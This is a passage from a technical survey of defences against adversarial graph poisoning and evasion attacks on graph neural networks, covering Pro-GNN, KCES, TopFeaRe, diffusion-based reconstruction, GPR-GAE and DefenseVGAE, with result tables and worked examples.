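| False, between similar nodes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With b = 1, the genuine edge between similar nodes keeps four times as much weight as the false edge between dissimilar ones. But the genuine edge between dissimilar nodes also drops to 0.2, because nothing in the formula distinguishes it from the false edge. Doubling b removes the false edge completely, but it also removes the genuine edge between dissimilar nodes and reduces the weight of the one between similar nodes. Jin and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Moderate values of α and λ improved accuracy on Cora, while large values greatly reduced it, and infinitely large values would delete the whole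 graph.

If the poisoned graph has no edge between two nodes, the first term becomes $s^2$ and the best weight is always zero, so these three terms can't restore a deleted edge. Only the rank term, which can fill a gap in a dense group, and the classification term can do that. The classification term can also weaken a false edge that can't be detected from the features, but it acts directly only on edges that affect the prediction for a labelled node. In a two-layer GCN, these edges all lie within two steps of a labelled node.

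### What the Pro-GNN experiments found

Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Polblogs. They used 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% for tuning, and averaged the results of ten runs. Metattack poisoned up to 25% of the edges. The table gives the accuracy on Cora in per cent.

| Budget (share of edges) | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
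| 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 |

These were large gains in 2020, and Pro-GNN became a standard baseline for later defences. A GCN that received no edges and classified each node by its own features reached 62.1% on Cora. At the 25% budget, the defender would therefore have done better to ignore the graph than to repair it with GCN-Jaccard or GCN-SVD. The same was true on Citeseer and PubMed. Pro-GNN beat the classifier without edges on all four datasets, by 7.6 percentage points on Cora, which suggests that it extracted useful information from a badly damaged graph.

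Much of that success came from the features. Without the feature smoothness term, Pro-GNN scored 56.5% on Cora at the 25% budget, below the classifier that used no edges. At the 5% budget, the term made almost no difference. When Jin and colleagues tested each term alone, the rank term helped most.

The benefit of learning the graph and the classifier together also varied with the budget. A two-stage version, which finished learning the graph before training the GNN, scored 73.7% on Cora at the 5% budget, worse than no defence. At 25% it scored 70.6%, slightly better than the joint version.

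In the rebuilt PubMed and Polblogs graphs, Pro-GNN gave the edges added by Metattack much lower weights than the genuine ones. When Nettack made five changes to each target in Citeseer, Pro-GNN improved on the undefended GCN by 23% and on the other defences by 11%.

Pro-GNN is slow on large graphs because S has an entry for every pair of nodes. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (Alchihabi and En, 2023) avoids optimising the full matrix. It uses truncated SVD to get a rough estimate, refines it while training the GNN, and prunes the weak connections.

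### Scoring edges without training

Kernel Complexity-Based Edge Sanitization (*KCES*; Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) returns to editing the graph once, but it replaces simple similarity with a measure of how hard the whole graph is to learn. It first averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. It then clusters the nodes and uses the clusters as stand-in labels, so it needs no real labels and no trained GNN.

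Next, they compute a matrix H that compares every pair of nodes. If $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are the averaged features of two nodes, scaled to length 1, the entry and the resulting complexity of the graph are:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j)\big)}{2\pi}, \qquad \mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{N}$$

The vector y contains the stand-in labels. Complexity is high when nodes with similar averaged features have different labels. For example, in a graph with only two nodes, where $\tilde{x}_1^{\top}\tilde{x}_2 = 0.5$, the diagonal entries of H are 1/2 and the off-diagonal entries are 1/6. The complexity is 3 if both labels are +1, and 6 if one is +1 and the other is −1.

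KCES scores each edge by deleting it, recomputing the complexity and taking the absolute value of the change. It then removes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Jia and colleagues prove that low complexity limits the test error for a very wide two-layer GNN, under several other assumptions.

This proof doesn't justify removing the high-scoring edges, because the score is an absolute value and doesn't show whether removing an edge raises or lowers the graph's complexity. If removing one edge lowers the complexity from 10 to 8, which helps, and removing another raises it from 10 to 12, which does harm, both edges score 2. The bound that Jia and colleagues derive for the graph after a deletion even becomes looser as the deleted edge's score rises.

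The evidence for KCES is therefore experimental. On poisoned versions of Cora and PubMed, removing the edges with the highest scores gave better accuracy than removing random edges, and removing those with the lowest scores gave the worst. With a budget of 25% of the edges, Metattack reduced the accuracy of an undefended GCN to 53.1% on Cora and 46.1% on PubMed. With KCES, the accuracy was 83.0% and 86.5%. On the clean graphs, the GCN was slightly more accurate with KCES than without it, at 84.0% and 86.2%. The tests also covered Citeseer, Polblogs and Flickr, as well as random changes, Nettack and two more untargeted attacks. KCES had the highest accuracy in nearly every case.

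KCES can achieve high accuracy without reliably finding the false edges. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues removed 75% of the edges in a poisoned PubMed graph. An attacker with a 25% budget can make at most a fifth of the poisoned graph's edges false, so at least 73% of the deleted edges would be genuine. The reconstruction is useful, but it recovers the original edges poorly. On Flickr, KCES raised accuracy on the clean graph from 56.2% to 76.3%, so part of its gain there comes from removing genuine edges that lower a GCN's accuracy.

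### A critical state of resilience

GCN-Jaccard and KCES both leave the defender to choose how many edges to delete. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TopFeaRe*, accepted at the USENIX Security conference, look for a natural stopping point in the theory of dynamical systems. They treat an attack as a disturbance and look for the state to which the graph would settle again. Two numbers describe the whole graph, r for its edges and q for its features:

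$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Mr + \frac{\langle\gamma_r\rangle q^h}{1 + \langle\gamma_r\rangle q^h}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -Cq + \frac{\langle\gamma_q\rangle r^h}{1 + \langle\gamma_q\rangle r^h}$$

M is the average degree centrality, a measure of how many neighbours the nodes have. C is the average feature difference between neighbours, $\langle\gamma_r\rangle$ and $\langle\gamma_q\rangle$ are average connection strengths, and h sets the shape of the curve. The critical state is a stable point where both rates are zero.

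Fan and colleagues adapted the equations for this state from the Michaelis–Menten equation, which biochemists use for enzyme reactions. They acknowledge that the choice is not based on any principle. Any other equation with a stable equilibrium could replace it, so the state is less of a natural property than its name suggests.

The repair procedure gives each pair of nodes a similarity score, with a weight of 0.3 on the overlap between their neighbourhoods up to two steps away and 0.7 on the cosine similarity of their features. It then deletes edges one at a time, starting with the least similar pair, and checks the connection strengths after each deletion. If node i has $K_i$ neighbours and a total feature difference of $F_i$ from them, each of its edges contributes $1/K_i$ to a topology sum and $1/F_i$ to a feature sum. The procedure keeps the deletion if either sum rises and restores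 the edge otherwise. It does not compute r or q at any point.

The feature sum is $K_i/F_i$, so it rises when the deleted neighbour was more different than average. For a node with four neighbours and a total difference of 4, the sum is 1. Deleting a neighbour with a difference of 2 raises it to 3/2, while deleting one with a difference of 0.5 lowers it to 3/3.5 ≈ 0.86. The topology sum, read literally, is always 1 for any node with neighbours, so it could never rise. In the experiments, however, the topology side alone improved accuracy, which suggests that the code computes the sum differently. Even with the critical state, the defender still has to tune a limit on the share of edges to delete.

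Fan and colleagues tested attack budgets of 5% to 25% of the edges on five datasets. At 25%, Metattack reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora to 44.0%, and TopFeaRe raised it to 75.2%. TopFeaRe also did slightly better than the undefended GCN on the clean graph.

The advantage was much smaller against the other untargeted attacks. CE-PGD chooses edges by their effect on the model's error, and DICE deletes links within groups and adds links between them. On Cora at the same budget, TopFeaRe beat GCN-Jaccard by only 0.6 points under CE-PGD and 1.3 under DICE. The Nettack test on Citeseer provides little evidence about TopFeaRe's defense, since five changes per target lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy only from 83.4% to 83.0%.

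### Comparing the results

Three of these papers tested some of the same methods on the same version of Cora, with the same proportions of nodes for training and testing, and with Metattack changing 25% of the edges. Their accuracy figures still differ widely.

| Method | Jin and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 47.5 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 60.8 | 75.3 | 64.9 |
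| GCN-SVD | 52.1 | 61.9 | 58.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7 | 63.4 | – |
| KCES | – | 83.0 | – |
| TopFeaRe | – | – | 75.2 |

Pro-GNN beats GCN-Jaccard by 9 points in one paper and loses to it by 12 in another. On PubMed at the same budget, GCN-Jaccard scores 83.7%, 84.2% and 44.5%. Differences in attack settings, tuning and the treatment of PubMed's non-binary features could all contribute to these discrepancies. In each column, the paper's own method scores highest. KCES's 8-point lead over TopFeaRe is therefore weak evidence that KCES is better, especially since the undefended GCN also scored 9 points higher in the KCES experiments.

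### What happens with injected nodes

*Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation* (2022) points out that GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN were all designed to defend against modification of the existing graph. Pro-GNN explicitly assumes that the feature matrix is clean, and injection attacks break that assumption.

Crude injected nodes are still easy to isolate. In the six-node graph, x has a feature of −5, and the squared difference between its feature and node 1's is 36, so the one-edge formula deletes the edge between them. But a more careful attacker can choose features that resemble the target's. A false paper with 20 words needs to share only one word with a 20-word target to pass GCN-Jaccard at a threshold of 0.02.

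The experiments in *GANI* show that this is a practical weakness. On Cora, GANI's injected nodes, which are meant to be hard to notice, lowered GCN-Jaccard's accuracy from 83.6% to 78.4%. The older injection attack TDGIA lowered it only to 82.7%, and Metattack to 81.6%.

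## Rebuilding a graph from random walks

An attacker who copies genuine features can get past a filter based on feature similarity. Random walks instead depend on how a node connects to the rest of the graph. Two nodes in the same community usually have many short paths between them, while a carelessly placed false edge is often the only short path between its endpoints. A defender can score each pair of nodes by how often walks lead from one to the other and build a new graph from the highest-scoring pairs.

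### Random walks and PageRank

At each step, a random walk is equally likely to move to any neighbour of its current node. The transition matrix T contains these probabilities:

$$T = AD^{-1}, \qquad T_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/d_j & \text{if an edge joins } i \text{ and } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and column j of T contains the probabilities of stepping from node j to each node. The entry $(T^k)_{ij}$ is the probability that a walk from j is at i after k steps.

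Personalised PageRank combines walks of every length. Before each step, the walk stops with probability α, so it has length k with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ and takes $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps on average. The score from j to i is the probability that a walk from j stops at i:

$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \alpha(1-\alpha)^k\, T^k = \alpha\,\big(I - (1-\alpha)T\big)^{-1}$$

α is usually called the restart probability because, in an equivalent version, the walk returns to its starting node instead of stopping.

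Generalised PageRank computes $\sum_k \gamma_k T^k$ for any sequence of weights $\gamma_k$. It was first used for clustering. *Spectro-Riemannian Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a cluster in this setting consists of the nodes whose scores, computed from a chosen starting node, exceed a threshold. *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced GPR-GNN, a classifier that learns the weights during training. A learned weight can be negative, and the model then subtracts the contribution of nodes at the corresponding distance.

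### From scores to a new graph

A defender could simulate thousands of walks from each node and count where they stop. With enough walks, these frequencies approach the entries of S, which the formula gives directly for a small graph. Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann (2019), in *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning*, turn the scores into a graph in four steps, a method they call graph diffusion convolution (GDC):

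1. Compute the transition matrix of the given graph.
2. Compute S, using the PageRank weights or another fixed sequence.
3. Keep the highest scores in each column, or all scores above a threshold, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rescale the remaining scores and train a GNN with them as edge weights.

The new graph can lack some of the old edges and contain new ones between nodes that had no edge between them. If the model needs an undirected graph, the defender averages S with its transpose.

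Klicpera and colleagues compare this process to smoothing the noise in an image. Diffusion changes each eigenvalue λ of the transition matrix to $\alpha/(1-(1-\alpha)\lambda)$. With α = 0.15, an eigenvalue of 1 stays at 1, while an eigenvalue of 0.5 falls to 0.26. Large eigenvalues describe communities and other large-scale structure, and small ones describe fine detail and noise. GCN-SVD uses a similar idea, but it discards everything below a cut-off, whereas diffusion weakens the detail gradually.

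On clean graphs, GDC improved the accuracy of several GNNs on six networks of citations, co-authors and products bought together. All six are homophilous, and Klicpera and colleagues say the method assumes homophily. In their preliminary experiments, GDC did not improve link prediction, the task of finding missing edges. The evidence that diffusion makes a graph more useful for classification is therefore stronger than the evidence that it recovers the original edges.

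### Two-step walks on the example graph

In the first placement of the six-node example, the injected node x has edges to nodes 1 and 5. Node 1 then has three neighbours: 2, 3 and x. A two-step walk from node 1 to node 2 must go through node 3, which also has three neighbours, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. No two-step walk leads from node 1 to x, because neither node 2 nor node 3 has an edge to x.

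In the second placement, x has edges to nodes 1 and 2. A walk can now go from node 1 through node 2 to x, again with probability 1/9. The table compares the two-step probabilities with full PageRank scores for α = 0.15.

| Placement of x | Walk | Direct edge | Two-step probability | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 to 2 | Genuine | 1/9 | 0.136 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 to x | False | 0 | 0.116 |
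| 1 and 5 | 1 to 5 | None | 1/6 | 0.104 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 to 4 | Genuine | 0 | 0.143 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | Genuine | 1/9 | 0.170 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 to x | False | 1/9 | 0.147 |

Suppose the defender keeps an edge only if a two-step walk also connects its endpoints, which means the edge must be part of a triangle. In the first placement, this rule removes both edges of x. It also removes the genuine edge between nodes 3 and 4, because that edge is the only bridge between the two classes. Losing the bridge doesn't hurt a classifier here, but it would mislead anyone studying how the two classes are connected.

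In the second placement, the rule again removes the bridge but keeps both edges of x. From node 1, x scores the same as the genuine node 3. If x has the feature −5, nodes 1 and 2 still change class. The attacker only had to choose two targets that were already linked, so that the false edges closed a triangle and passed the test.

Another problem is that creating new edges from the two-step probabilities can connect the two classes directly. In the first placement, a two-step walk from node 1 is more likely to end at node 5 than at node 2, because x links the two classes. The reconstruction could therefore join nodes 1 and 5, although the attacker never added that edge. Deleting x afterwards would not remove it.

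PageRank also counts one-step walks, so every existing edge gets a positive score, and both the bridge and the false edge survive more easily. In the first placement, the false edge between 1 and x has an average score of 0.145 over the two directions and the bridge has 0.143, so no threshold can remove the false edge and keep the bridge.

### The length of the walks

Very short walks add little to the edges the defender already has, and in most connected graphs the final position of a very long walk depends almost entirely on the nodes' degrees, not on where the walk started. On clean graphs, Klicpera and colleagues got the best accuracy with restart probabilities between 0.05 and 0.2, which correspond to average walk lengths of 19 and 4 steps.

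In a poisoned graph, longer walks are also more likely to cross a false edge. If each step has a 1% chance of doing so, a PageRank walk avoids all false edges with probability α/(1 − 0.99(1 − α)). This is 96% for α = 0.2 and 84% for α = 0.05.

Detectors of fake accounts face the same trade-off. According to *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015), they assume that few links connect fake and real accounts, that the defender knows at least one genuine account, and that the genuine part of the network is fast-mixing. In a fast-mixing network, the probability that a walk ends at a given account soon becomes roughly proportional to that account's degree. A walk of the right length can then spread through the genuine accounts before it is likely to reach a fake one. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) explains that SybilGuard's walks have a length proportional to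 √n log n, where n is the number of accounts. Walks in a network of 100 million accounts would therefore be about 13 times as long as in a network of one million.

These assumptions often fail. *iPersea* (2014) points out that the detectors need a genuine network without small cuts, places where only a few edges connect large groups. The bridge between nodes 3 and 4 is such a cut. Measured social networks also mix more slowly than the detectors require. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) explains that the detectors also rely on real users rarely accepting links from fake accounts, and this assumption failed on Renren.

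*A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems* (2019) tested a detector based on simulated PageRank walks, which wrongly marked about 30% of honest nodes as fake on average. With a restart probability of 0.1, errors rose sharply when the attacker had about five edges to honest nodes. The paper concludes that the method is not resistant to fake accounts in practice, because nothing stops a walk from crossing into the fake region.

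### How an attack changes the walks

Poisoning a graph also distorts the random walks a defender computes from it. In the clean example graph, a two-step walk from node 1 to node 2 has a probability of 1/6. Adding x to nodes 1 and 5 reduces this to 1/9, because a third of the walks from node 1 now leave through x. The genuine edge between nodes 1 and 2 loses a third of its score even though the attacker didn't change it.

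The most direct evidence that attackers can exploit this comes from anomaly detection. In *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection*, Lai, Waniek and colleagues (2023) poisoned graphs to hide nodes from detectors that use PageRank. One detector used a graph of papers and authors, and flagged an author if walks seldom connected the author's papers to each other. Another linked similar network connections from KDD-99, an intrusion-detection dataset, and flagged those that walks seldom visited.

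The attacker targeted nodes among the 100 most anomalous and could add or delete edges, up to a set percentage of the targets' total degree. Lai and colleagues optimised the changes in two ways. The table shows the percentage of targets that escaped detection, using the better of the two results in each case.

| Graph | Share of nodes flagged | No attack | 40% budget | 100% budget | Random edges, 100% budget |
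|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and authors | 10% | 0 | 36 | 82 | 0 |
| KDD-99, cosine similarity | 5% | 4.5 | 62 | 87.5 | 8.5 |

Random additions barely helped the attacker, so the detectors could tolerate ordinary noise but not deliberately chosen changes. On KDD-99, the attacker mainly changed edges between targets and other nodes, and tended to give the targets more neighbours. These changes involved only about 1% to 6% of the nodes.

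Lai and colleagues also proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This gives the defender little protection, because an attacker doesn't need the best set. The researchers' approximate attacks took at most 35 seconds on any of the four graphs they tested.

The results don't directly measure how well a reconstruction would withstand an attack, because the attacker changed edges instead of injecting nodes, and the detectors flagged anomalies instead of rebuilding the graph. The attacker also knew all the data and the detector. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes that an attacker on a real social network would first have to learn the network's structure and which accounts the defender trusts. Still, the attack optimised the same kind of score that a defender would use to choose edges, so it could in principle raise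 the score of a false edge.

### Diffusion as a defence

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, tested whether GDC protects a classifier. They attacked Cora-ML with PR-BCD, which searches random blocks of possible edges for the changes that most increase the model's error. The number of edge changes was at most 10% of the graph's edge count. They optimised the attack against an ordinary GCN and then tested the other models on the attacked graph. The table shows accuracy in this evasion test, in per cent.

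| Method | Clean graph | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 64.5 |
| GCN with GDC | 84.2 | 67.4 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| GCN-SVD | 78.1 | 72.4 |
| GDC with Soft Median | 82.4 | 75.2 |

Diffusion alone raised accuracy under attack by only 2.9 points, compared with 1.5 points on the clean graph. Accuracy rose much more when Geisler and colleagues also replaced the GCN's weighted sum with the Soft Median, which gives less weight to neighbours whose representations are far from the median of the neighbourhood.

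The comparison didn't include the Soft Median without diffusion, so it doesn't separate their effects. Diffusion probably helps the median by giving it more neighbours to work with. A node in Cora-ML has fewer than six neighbours on average, so a few false edges can outnumber the genuine ones. The combined defence keeps up to 64 PageRank scores per node, according to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*

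### GPR-GAE

GDC applies the same weights to every edge and does not learn to recognize false edges. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, train a separate model, GPR-GAE, to recognize them. GPR-GAE is a graph autoencoder, which turns a graph into internal representations and predicts the edges from them. It repairs the graph before an independently trained GNN classifies the nodes.

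Many graph autoencoders use GCN layers, which tend to make neighbouring nodes alike. If the edge between two nodes is false, this hides the difference that would have revealed it. GPR-GAE instead uses eight generalised PageRank filters, which cover different distances:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\,\bar{A}^{m} X W, \qquad \bar{A} = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7$$

W is a learned matrix that transforms the features, and $\gamma_{k,m}$ is the learned weight that filter k gives to information from m steps away. The scaled adjacency matrix $\bar{A}$ has no edges from nodes to themselves, so that a node's own features don't dominate. For example, a filter with a negative weight at one step and a positive weight at two steps suppresses a node's direct neighbours and emphasises their neighbours. The model joins all eight results into one long representation for each node.

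To score an edge, a small neural network takes the representations of both endpoints and produces a number between 0 and 1. The result can depend on which endpoint comes first, so the model scores both orders and averages the two scores.

Training uses a clean graph but no class labels, which is why Lee and Park call it self-supervised. Each round has four steps:

1. Add random false edges, 1.5 times as many as the graph originally had.
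2. Hide 20% of the original edges and 20% of the added ones.
3. Give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.
4. Adjust the model to give high scores to the original edges and low scores to the added ones, with a penalty if the two orders of an edge disagree.

After training, GPR-GAE repairs the test graph in repeated steps:

$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \eta\,\big(\hat{A}^{(t)} - A^{(t)}\big)$$

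$\hat{A}^{(t)}$ contains the model's scores for the current graph $A^{(t)}$, and η sets the size of the step. Lee and Park use η = 1, so each step replaces the old edge weights with the new scores. If a false edge's weight falls from 1 to 0.3, the edge has less effect on the filters in the next step, and the model can score the surrounding edges more accurately. The process stops after five steps or when the weights change by no more than 0.1%. The classifier receives the final weights, which are not rounded to 0 or 1.

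In Lee and Park's derivation, the amount of computation grows with the number of edges, not the number of node pairs. This implies that GPR-GAE reweights the edges in the attacked graph and doesn't search for deleted ones.

They also prove that the steps converge if the model always shrinks the distance between two slightly different graphs by a fixed factor below 1. In tests with 100 pairs of randomly altered graphs per dataset, the largest factor ranged from 0.28 on Citeseer to 0.46 on Cora-ML. These tests used random edges, so they don't rule out a larger factor for edges chosen by an attacker. The proof guarantees only that the process reaches a stable graph, which may differ from the clean one.

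### What the GPR-GAE experiments found

Lee and Park tested evasion attacks on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and Chameleon. The models had no access to the test nodes during training, so they couldn't memorise the clean graph. In the main experiment on Cora, PR-BCD attacked each defence with full knowledge of its design and weights. Each attack budget is a fraction of half the targeted nodes' total degree.

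| Model | Clean | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GDC with Soft Median | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| GPR-GNN with adversarial training | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
| GCN after GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 |

Lee and Park trained several classifiers on attacked graphs, a method called adversarial training, and GPR-GNN was the strongest of them. At the largest attack budget, a GCN with GPR-GAE scored 12.8 points higher than this GPR-GNN, and adding GPR-GAE did not reduce the GCN's accuracy on clean graphs. When the attack also limited the changes around each node, the GCN with GPR-GAE still scored 72.5% at a 50% budget.

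GPR-GAE also performed best on the heterophilous graph Chameleon. It learned positive and negative weights on both Chameleon and Cora, whereas GDC's PageRank weights are all positive. This is some evidence that learned walks depend less on homophily than fixed ones.

To compare GPR-GAE with other repair methods, Lee and Park optimised the attack against an ordinary GCN, then tested the defences on the attacked graph. On Citeseer at a 50% budget, GPR-GAE scored 66.4%, compared with 46.7% for GCN-SVD and 40.6% for GCN-Jaccard. On ogbn-arxiv, it raised the GCN's accuracy from 33.1% to 42.3%, still far below the GCN's clean accuracy of 69.1%. An attack designed against GPR-GAE needed too much memory on ogbn-arxiv, so we don't know how robust GPR-GAE is on that graph to an attacker who knows the defence.

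Lee and Park then changed parts of the model and repeated the transferred attack on Citeseer. Replacing the PageRank filters with a two-layer GCN made the defence perform poorly, especially under attack. A single repair step that deleted low-scoring edges was more accurate on the clean graph than the repeated steps but lost more accuracy under attack. Limiting the filters to two steps, adding edges from nodes to themselves, omitting the random weights, and training with fewer false edges all gave worse results overall.

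These experiments did not test poisoning or injected nodes. The attacker changed only edges, so the features the filters combined were always genuine. More importantly, training treats every edge in the starting graph as correct. If a defender trained GPR-GAE on a poisoned graph, the model would learn to give high scores to the attacker's edges too.

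## Training a denoiser on a graph that is already poisoned

GPR-GAE is a denoiser, a model that takes a damaged graph and predicts a cleaner one. Denoisers learn what is normal from a training graph, but a defender against poisoning may have only the poisoned graph. Some methods train on that graph, while others need clean data.

### Graph autoencoders

The encoder of a graph autoencoder compresses the information about each node into a short list of numbers, the node's latent vector. The decoder uses two nodes' latent vectors to predict whether an edge joins them. Training adjusts both to make the predicted edges match the given graph as closely as possible. The defender then replaces the given graph with the predicted one.

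*DefenseVGAE* was an early defence of this kind. Its encoder is a two-layer GCN that gives each node a normal distribution over 16 numbers, and training draws the latent vector $z_i$ from it. A penalty keeps all these distributions close to a standard normal. The decoder multiplies two latent vectors:

$$p(A_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i^{\top} z_j}}$$

Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, but the latent vectors contain only about 43,000 numbers. The model can't store every pair separately, so it does best by learning patterns that many edges share. It may fail to encode an irregular edge because doing so would leave less room for those patterns.

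Suppose an attacker adds an edge between nodes 1 and 5 of the clean six-node graph, and the autoencoder represents each node with one number. The autoencoder can place class A at +2 and class B at −2, which gives an edge probability of 0.98 between nodes of the same class and 0.02 between nodes of different classes. The false edge disappears from the reconstruction, and so does the genuine bridge between nodes 3 and 4. To reproduce the false edge, the model would have to move node 1 to the negative side, which would remove node 1's edges to nodes 2 and 3.

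With two numbers per node, the model can fit the false edge without changing any other prediction. It can place node 1 at (2, 3), node 5 at (−2, 3) and the others at (2, 0) or (−2, 0). The product for nodes 1 and 5 is then −4 + 9 = 5, which gives the false edge a probability of 0.99. Limited capacity therefore filters out irregular edges only when the model has no spare numbers to encode them.

The decoder scores every pair of nodes, and DefenseVGAE trains a GCN on only the highest-scoring pairs. In the Nettack experiments, it kept 20 times as many edges as the given graph had, on the reasoning that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. At least 95% of the reconstructed edges were therefore absent from the given graph. Adding these edges may help a classifier, but the result is very poor as edge recovery.

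The autoencoder trains on the poisoned graph, which every defender has. The table shows percentage accuracy after poisoning. The Nettack rows cover 500 target nodes that a GCN had classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | Attack | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | DefenseVGAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack, 1 change per target | 54.8 | 68.6 | 81.8 |
| Cora | Nettack, 5 changes per target | 3.6 | 15.4 | 19.0 |
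| Citeseer | Nettack, 5 changes per target | 1.2 | 39.4 | 20.6 |
| Cora | Metattack, 5% of edges | 67.4 | 71.6 | 67.8 |
| Citeseer | Metattack, 5% of edges | 53.5 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

DefenseVGAE works well against a single false edge and loses less than two points on the clean graphs. With five changes, false edges can outnumber a target's genuine ones, and the autoencoder may then learn the false neighbours as the pattern for that node. Under Metattack on Cora, the reconstruction was hardly better than no defence.

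### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate data by reversing a process that destroys it. Despite the name, it has little in common with GDC, which spreads scores along random walks. *NADD* (2026), a paper on diffusion-based purification, explains why diffusion models are used as a defence. The defender adds random noise to the attacked data to drown out the attacker's changes, and the trained model then removes the noise. Enough noise makes clean and attacked data indistinguishable, but it also destroys genuine detail.

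For a graph, each noise step goes through all pairs of nodes. With probability $\beta_t$ it redraws the entry for a pair, making it an edge with probability p, and otherwise it leaves the entry alone. After t steps, the probability of an edge is:

$$\Pr\big(A^{(t)}_{ij} = 1\big) = \bar{\alpha}_t A_{ij} + (1 - \bar{\alpha}_t)\,p, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1 - \beta_s)$$

If p = 0, the noise only deletes edges. With $\beta_t$ = 0.1 at every step, an edge survives ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. False edges survive as often as genuine ones, so uniform noise doesn't reduce the share of false edges on average. The network that puts edges back has to distinguish the false ones from the genuine ones.

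The developer trains this network by adding noise to a graph many times and having the network learn to remove it. The network learns which edges are typical of the training graph. On its own, it would generate a plausible graph of the same kind instead of the defender's own graph, so purification methods add guidance that steers the result towards the graph being repaired.

### The Graph Defense Diffusion Model

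He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Defense Diffusion Model*, set p = 0, so their model (GDDM) learns to rebuild a graph from nothing. Against an untargeted attack, it starts with an empty graph and repeats the first three of these steps:

1. Select nodes that should gain edges. A node is more likely to be chosen if it still has far fewer edges than in the attacked graph.
2. Score pairs of selected nodes, using their degrees and the edges rebuilt so far, and draw new edges at random according to the scores.
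3. Delete any new edge that is absent from the attacked graph. He and colleagues call this the structure refiner.
4. At the end, find the k edges whose endpoints have the most dissimilar features, and delete those with at least one endpoint of low degree.

The degree condition in step 4 is based on GraD, an untargeted attack that improves on Metattack and often links nodes with few neighbours. The feature comparison reintroduces the homophily assumption behind GCN-Jaccard.

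Because of step 3, GDDM can never restore an edge that the attacker deleted. The refiner can't identify edges the attacker added either, since they are all in the attacked graph. An added edge disappears only if the network fails to propose it or step 4 removes it. Still, the method depends heavily on the refiner. As the share of Cora's edges changed by GraD rose from 5% to 25%, GDDM's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 69.8%, but without the refiner it was 32.5% at every attack budget. Removing step 4 lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

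Against a targeted attack, GDDM deletes all edges of the target nodes and rebuilds only those edges, keeping the rest of the attacked graph. The defender must know which nodes the attacker is targeting. The table compares this strategy with the untargeted one after Nettack made five changes to each target. All targets had more than ten neighbours.

| Dataset | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GDDM, untargeted strategy | GDDM, known targets |
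|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.6 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 78.7 |
| Citeseer | 43.3 | 52.5 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| PubMed | 65.8 | 83.5 | 77.4 | 86.9 |

On Cora and PubMed, GDDM does worse than GCN-Jaccard unless it is given the targets. A bank could use the targeted strategy to protect a short list of accounts, but a platform couldn't use it without knowing which of its users are under attack.

GDDM also trains on clean graph data, although He and colleagues test it against poisoning. A defender with a clean copy of the same graph could train the classifier on that copy instead. The PubMed test is closer to a real poisoning case because the defender needs only a clean graph of a similar kind. He and colleagues could train the network on Cora and apply it to PubMed without retraining because it uses node degrees instead of features.

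### DiffSP

In *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) present DiffSP, which trains its classifier and its diffusion model on clean graphs. They call it prior-free because it assumes neither homophily nor low rank. But access to clean graphs is also a strong assumption, and a defender against poisoning usually doesn't have them. Clean graphs are easier to get when the task is to classify many separate graphs, such as molecules, because some may come from a trusted source.

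DiffSP tries to direct more noise at the parts of the graph that look attacked. It measures how unusual a node's position is by its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID):

$$\Gamma_i = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

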